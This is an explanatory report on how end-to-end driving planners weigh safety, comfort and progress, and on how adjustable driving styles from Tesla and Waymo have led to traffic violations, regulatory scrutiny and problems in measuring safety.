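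Developers should include at least one measure that they did not use for training or for choosing between versions. For a policy trained on PDMS, this could be the corrected comfort score on Bench2Drive or blind comparisons by several people. A new simulator that builds its score from the same rules, as BridgeSim does, is only partly independent. KE:SAI tests one set of weights on six benchmarks without tuning them for each one, which makes it harder to benefit from the quirks of any single benchmark. It also publishes a log of more than 50 experiments, including those that failed. Tests in real cars would be more independent, but Yang and colleagues list the shortage of such tests among the main problems in evaluating post-trained policies.

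## Changing the trade-off after training, and who answers for it

Most of the methods described so far fix the balance between safety, comfort and progress during training. GigaFlow is an exception because its policy receives the weights as an input. A planner can also let the balance be changed without retraining if it proposes several trajectories, predicts separate scores for each one, and applies the weights only when choosing among them.

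*Driving on Registers* presents a planner of this kind, called DrivoR. It generates 64 candidate trajectories from four camera images. A separate part of the network, the scorer, receives the finished candidates and predicts six scores for each: the five components of PDMS and one for driving in the right direction. The car follows the candidate with the highest total:

NC^a × DAC^b × DDC^c × (w₁EP + w₂TTC + w₃C) / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃)

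DDC is the direction score, and the other abbreviations are the same as in PDMS. The developer can change the exponents a, b and c and the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ at any time. The exponents have an effect because the scorer outputs estimates between 0 and 1. A predicted no-collision score of 0.97 stays at 0.97 with an exponent of 1 but falls to 0.74 with an exponent of 10.

Suppose a parked van blocks half the lane and another car is approaching from the opposite direction. The planner proposes three trajectories, all of which stay on the road and face the right way. With the usual PDMS weights of 5 for progress and 5 for time to collision, the comfort weight decides between the first two:

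| Candidate | No collision | Progress | Time to collision | Comfort | Total, comfort weight 2 | Total, comfort weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate hard and pass first | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Slow down and pass second | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Stop behind the van | 0.995 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.68 |

The choice switches from the first candidate to the second at a comfort weight of about 2.1. Raising the no-collision exponent to 10 while leaving the comfort weight at 2 has the same effect.

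Adjusting DrivoR's comfort weight would rarely change its driving, because its chosen trajectories, like those of most policies, already score 100 on NAVSIM's comfort test. A comfort setting that passengers could feel would need a finer measure, such as the levels of acceleration that participants rated in de Winkel and colleagues' study.

The DrivoR team produced a more cautious version for NAVSIM's second, harder benchmark by changing only the weights. It raised the exponents to 10 for collisions, 13 for staying on the road and 6 for direction, and set the weights to 14 for time to collision, 15 for progress and 2 for comfort. Progress now made up 48% of the weighted average instead of 42%, and comfort 6% instead of 17%. Those two changes alone would suggest more progress and less comfort, but the car made less progress and was safer and more comfortable, presumably because the large exponents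 ruled out most of the hasty trajectories. The team chose these settings on seven scenes, some of which are also in the test set, although the benchmark's organisers approved this.

### When the good trajectory is missing

If the planner in the van example had never generated the second candidate, the car would still accelerate hard at a comfort weight of 4, because that option scores 0.74 and stopping behind the van scores 0.68. A passenger who had asked for a smoother ride would get the roughest trajectory available. The car would stop behind the van only at a weight above about 5.3.

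DrivoR's PDMS on validation scenes rose from 80.1 with one candidate to 87.6 with eight and 90.0 with 64. Doubling the number to 128 made no difference.

Xu, Zablocki and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, use the scorer to look for new trajectories while the car drives. Their method, TOAD, starts from the trajectory that a planner has chosen:

1. It converts the trajectory into a series of accelerations and turning rates and draws 64 random variations.
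2. The scorer rates each variation, and TOAD subtracts penalties for discomfort and for distance from the original.
3. TOAD keeps the best eight and draws the next 64 variations around their average.
4. After five rounds, it returns either the final average or the original trajectory, whichever scores higher once the discomfort penalty is included.

When the planner already contains a suitable scorer, the search adds only 1.9 milliseconds. On NAVSIM's second benchmark, the search raised DrivoR's EPDMS from 54.6 to 56.3 and that of iPad, a weaker planner, from 34.7 to 49.8. Most of iPad's gain came from the scorer, since re-ranking iPad's own candidates with DrivoR's scorer raised its score to 45.6. Re-ranking lowered the score of another planner, Hydra-MDP, from 40.9 to 37.3, while searching raised it to 49.7.

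A search is also likely to select trajectories that the scorer overrates, and the more candidates it searches, the larger the overrating tends to be. Suppose all candidates are equally good and the scorer's errors are random, with a standard deviation of 0.05. On average, the top-scoring of 64 candidates will then have a score about 0.12 too high, and the top-scoring of 6,400 about 0.19 too high.

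Xu, Zablocki and colleagues observed that scorers trained to rate only a fixed set of trajectories became unreliable when TOAD moved outside that set. With one such scorer, DrivoR's EPDMS fell from 54.6 to 24.7. It recovered to 54.2 when TOAD stopped once the scorer's confidence dropped and accepted a new trajectory only if the planner's own scorer also rated it higher. Even with DrivoR's scorer, iPad's results peaked after five rounds and then declined. Removing the penalty for distance from the original lowered both planners' scores by more than four points.

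The averages also don't show the losses in individual scenes. On the harder benchmark, TOAD made the result worse in 21% to 35% of scenes, depending on the planner, and much worse in 5% to 17%. The serious failures included leaving the road in narrow passages and following other cars too closely.

### Smoothing a finished plan

*Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* proposes a more limited correction that needs no scorer. The method, ECO, keeps the last point of the planned trajectory and the car's recent positions fixed and moves the points in between. It minimises

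3 × roughness + 8 × sharp turning + 0.05 × distance from the original plan

Roughness is the sum of the squared changes in step length. If a plan places the car at 0, 5, 8 and 15 metres, its steps are 5, 3 and 7 metres. The changes are −2 and 4, so the roughness is 20. Moving the third point from 8 to 10 metres makes every step 5 metres and the roughness 0. The car still arrives at the same place at the same time, so smoothing a single plan this way doesn't reduce progress.

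The team tested ECO in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that reconstructs real scenes. With ECO, the score of VaVAM, one of the students from the OPTED experiments, rose from 18.1 to 31.0 out of 100. Its comfort component rose from 14 to 97, while its no-collision component rose only from 52 to 54. VaVAM also improved in AlpaSim, where the score has no comfort term, from 11.0 to 24.5 with the default controller. Switching to a different controller without ECO gave a larger gain, to 32.8, and adding ECO then raised the score to 39.2. Much of ECO's benefit may therefore come from correcting a mismatch between the plans and the controller that follows them.

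ECO does not account for other road users. If the policy plans to drive through a crossing where it should stop, ECO makes the drive smoother but cannot add the stop. In HUGSIM, gains were large in easy scenes and small in the hardest ones, and three of the five policies tested there had a lower no-collision score with ECO than without it.

### Learning a personal style

Choosing weights by hand requires passengers to know what they want in terms of the planner's scores. *Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead tries to infer each person's driving style. Thirty people filled in a questionnaire about their background and driving habits, then each drove 20 scenarios in CARLA with a steering wheel and pedals. The training procedure turns each questionnaire into a list of numbers, called a user embedding, and does the same for each person's driving. It makes the two lists similar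 when they belong to the same person and different when they don't. The trained system can then estimate a new user's style from the questionnaire alone.

The driving policy receives this embedding and makes small adjustments to the speed and steering of a base policy, SimLingo. Passengers can also give instructions such as "I'm in a rush". For these, the policy learns from the reward

w_s × [TTC ≥ β] + w_e × exp(−α|v − v_pref|) + w_c × [steering and acceleration within limits]

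Each square bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, v is the car's speed, and α sets how quickly the reward falls as v moves away from the preferred speed v_pref. GPT-5 proposes the weights, preferred speed, comfort limits and minimum time to collision β for each instruction, within preset bounds, and experts review them. On Bench2Drive, the instructions had these effects:

| Instruction style | Average speed | Distance to the car ahead | Successful routes | Driving score |
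|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 6.2 m/s | 30.1 m | 71.6% | 82.7 |
| Neutral | 6.3 m/s | 27.6 m | 71.0% | 82.0 |
| Aggressive | 7.7 m/s | 26.4 m | 67.4% | 79.5 |

When Wang and colleagues kept the three weights fixed and varied only the thresholds, all three styles drove at almost the same speed. The 3-point gap in driving score between the conservative and aggressive styles could be due to chance, given how much scores vary between runs. But in emergency-braking scenarios, an aggressive instruction lowered the score for all four drivers whose results they list. The largest drop, from 95.1 to 84.0, was for a driver whose usual style was already fast.

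Ten evaluators compared the policy's driving with recordings of those four drivers, two of whom had contributed no training data, and gave average similarity ratings between 7.8 and 8.7 out of 10. This is good evidence that the policy can imitate a style, at least in a simulator, but weaker evidence that passengers would enjoy the result, because Basu and colleagues' participants preferred to be driven more defensively than they drove themselves.

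An aggressive instruction also lowers the minimum time to collision. The passenger gets a faster trip, but the people in the car ahead share the extra risk without having agreed to it.

### Tesla's speed profiles

Carmakers already sell adjustable driving styles. Version 10.3 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta offered Chill, Average and Assertive modes, and InsideEVs reports that Average and Assertive let the car roll through stop signs without fully stopping, which is illegal. In October 2025, Tesla added a slower profile called Sloth and a faster one called Mad Max. According to the release notes in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20*, more assertive profiles now had higher maximum speeds, and the scroll wheel on the steering wheel changed the profile instead of setting an exact margin above the speed limit.

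The US owner's manual, Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, lists five profiles:

- Sloth, the default, drives under the speed limit.
- Chill uses slower lanes and changes lanes as little as possible.
- Standard matches the flow of traffic.
- Hurry drives faster and changes lanes more often.
- Mad Max drives faster still, with more frequent lane changes.

Each profile bundles speed with lane changes, so no profile suits a driver who wants to keep up with traffic but stay in one lane. Tesla also uses data from other Teslas and the speed of nearby vehicles to decide how fast the car should drive, and a car that matches other drivers will speed where most of them do.

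Another version of the manual, also titled *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, lists no profiles. Drivers with this version can set a maximum speed as a fixed percentage above the detected limit, and Tesla warns them that they are responsible for the car's speed at all times. Tesla notes that features can vary by region, vehicle and software version, but does not explain this difference in the manual.

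Within weeks of Mad Max's release, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked Tesla for more information. Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About 'Mad Max' Driver Assistance Mode* (2025) quotes the agency as saying the human driver is "fully responsible" for driving and obeying traffic law. NHTSA had opened an investigation earlier that month into 2.9 million Teslas with FSD, based on 58 reports of traffic violations that included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. The OECD's incident monitor, in *Tesla's FSD 'Mad Max' Mode Promotes Aggressive, Law-Breaking AI Driving* (2025), classified the mode as a hazard, meaning it could plausibly cause harm, but identified no new injury.

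Concerns about speed have continued. In September 2026, a Belgian road-safety group found that FSD exceeded the limit in most of the 30 km/h zones where the group tested it around Brussels, and that it tried to overtake cyclists illegally (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits, attempted prohibited cyclist passes*). The next month, NHTSA was reviewing a petition alleging speeding by Tesla's fleet of about 1,000 robotaxis, but had not yet decided whether to investigate (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*).

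### Waymo's more assertive cars

Waymo changed its cars' driving style for everybody at once. In June 2025, SFist (2025) described Waymos that began to roll forward at a crosswalk when a pedestrian had almost cleared the road. Many human drivers do this, although it is technically against the rules. Chris Ludwick, a senior director at Waymo, later confirmed to The Wall Street Journal that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive" (*Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, 2025).

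Ludwick's reason was that passive cars disrupt other traffic, especially in a city as busy as San Francisco. One passenger told The Wall Street Journal she had sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car while someone unloaded furniture. She used to avoid Waymos for trips downtown but now takes them. The same article describes a pedestrian who was startled when a Waymo accelerated as soon as he had walked past the front of it. He liked the cars better when they followed traffic law strictly.

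California police at first could not ticket a driverless car, because a citation had to go to a licensed person. Officers in San Bruno watched a Waymo make an illegal U-turn and could not cite anyone. Since July 1, 2026, police have been able to send the manufacturer a "notice of AV noncompliance", which the state's Department of Motor Vehicles reviews, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026).

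Regulators went further in November 2026, when California banned Waymo from its freeways. One of the company's cars had tried to get past police cars that were holding back traffic on a freeway near San Francisco while a crew cleared debris, and officers had to block it with their cruisers (Potter, *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*). Other Waymos had entered closed lanes. After the ban, Waymo suspended highway driving nationwide (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). It also recalled 4,488 vehicles, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which counts 11 closed-lane incidents since October 1, none of which caused a collision.

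Nobody has shown that the more assertive style caused these incidents. But looking for a way around stopped traffic is useful behind a delivery van and dangerous behind a police roadblock. A single assertiveness setting cannot distinguish these cases, because the right behaviour depends on why the traffic has stopped.

### What a passenger can reasonably choose

Passengers can reasonably control choices that mainly affect the people inside the car, such as how gently it pulls away on an empty road, how slowly it takes a bend when nobody is behind, and whether it waits for an easier gap to change lanes. Speeding past a school or leaving a cyclist less room puts other people at risk, so a passenger's preference does not justify either.

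Many choices fall between these extremes, and caution can also burden others. IO+'s *TU Delft research makes self-driving cars safer and more human* (2026) describes a car behind a cyclist on a narrow road with a solid centre line. If the car obeys the line, a queue builds up behind it. If it overtakes, the cyclist and any oncoming drivers bear most of the risk. Lucas Suryana, a researcher at TU Delft, has developed an extra software layer that takes such human considerations into account alongside traffic rules.

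A developer could let passengers set the balance between comfort and progress but apply it only to trajectories that meet fixed minimums for safety and legality. In the van example, a minimum predicted no-collision score of 0.98 would rule out accelerating hard, whatever comfort weight the passenger chose. If the planner failed to generate the smoother pass, the car would stop behind the van. This check would still depend on the scorer, so a dangerous trajectory could meet the minimum if the scorer overrated its safety. Learned judges that decide which rules apply in a scene have the same weakness.

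Responsibility currently depends on whether there is a human driver. A Tesla owner who selects the Mad Max profile is responsible for any speeding that results, even though Tesla designed the profile. When a driverless taxi commits a traffic violation in California, the notice goes to the manufacturer. If a robotaxi company let passengers choose a faster driving style, the company would presumably still be responsible for any violations.

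### What disengagements and crashes measure

A disengagement is any moment when an automated system stops driving. Tesla's FSD disengages when the driver brakes, steers or presses a button, but also when someone opens a door or the driver ignores repeated warnings to pay attention. Tesla tells drivers that disengagements they initiate are expected. A raw count of disengagements therefore mixes dangerous mistakes with changes of plan, as the takeover logs described earlier do.

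In the mid-2010s, California began requiring companies that tested cars with safety drivers to report disengagements every year. The reports covered technical failures and cases in which the driver had to take over for safety, so each company had to judge which takeovers counted. Cars with nobody at the wheel produce no driver takeovers.

Disengagements also reflect the driver's experience more than that of people outside the car. Suppose drivers take over ten times in 1,000 km, six times because the car hesitates and four times because it passes someone too closely. After an update makes the car more assertive, they take over once for hesitation and six times for close passes over the same distance. Total disengagements have fallen by 30%, even though takeovers for close passes have risen by half.

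Crash counts measure actual harm, but crashes are too rare for a quick comparison of driving profiles. Suppose one profile has a crash every million kilometres and another has 20% more crashes over the same distance. Each would need to cover about 220 million km before the expected difference was twice its standard deviation. Even then, the comparison could mislead, because drivers probably choose faster profiles on different roads and in different moods than slower ones. Crash counts also leave out speeding, near misses and frightened pedestrians.

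It can also be hard to determine whether the system was driving. After a Tesla hit a house in Texas in June 2026 and killed a woman inside, local authorities first reported that driver assistance was on. Federal investigators later found that the driver had overridden FSD by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*. NHTSA's 2021 crash-reporting order covered crashes in which the system had been on at any time in the preceding 30 seconds. That window prevents a maker from excluding a crash because the system switched off at the last moment, but it also includes crashes that the driver caused.

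### What makers have to document

Several rules require makers to record failures. Crash reports identify the vehicle and state whether automation was in use. A recall filing describes the defect, the vehicles affected and the remedy. Waymo's second recall in November 2026, for example, concerned a car that stopped for a police officer's hand signal, lost sight of the officer and drove into another vehicle. Waymo had begun sending the software fix in mid-September, about two months before the filing became public.

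The public often sees only part of these records. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, describes a fatal crash in New Jersey. Tesla's data confirmed that driver assistance was on, but the published version contained redactions. Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* covers a separate NHTSA investigation of how FSD handles glare, fog and dust. It reports that nearly all of the 55 documents on the agency's page were fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

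Crash reports and recall filings are also organised around individual failures, so they are not designed to show how a maker balances progress against caution. To compare driving styles, an investigator would need to know which profile and software version were active, how far cars had driven with each, and when the maker changed the settings.

Regulators can also set requirements for behaviour without seeing any weights. TU Delft and Waymo have built a model of how human drivers brake and swerve when a car ahead stops suddenly, an oncoming vehicle enters their lane or another driver fails to yield. IO+ reports that Waymo already uses it to compare its cars with human drivers, and one of the researchers suggests that it could help turn safety expectations into measurable requirements. A test based on this model would cover emergencies, but rules on how closely a car may pass a cyclist, or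 how soon it may move off behind a pedestrian, would need their own measurements.
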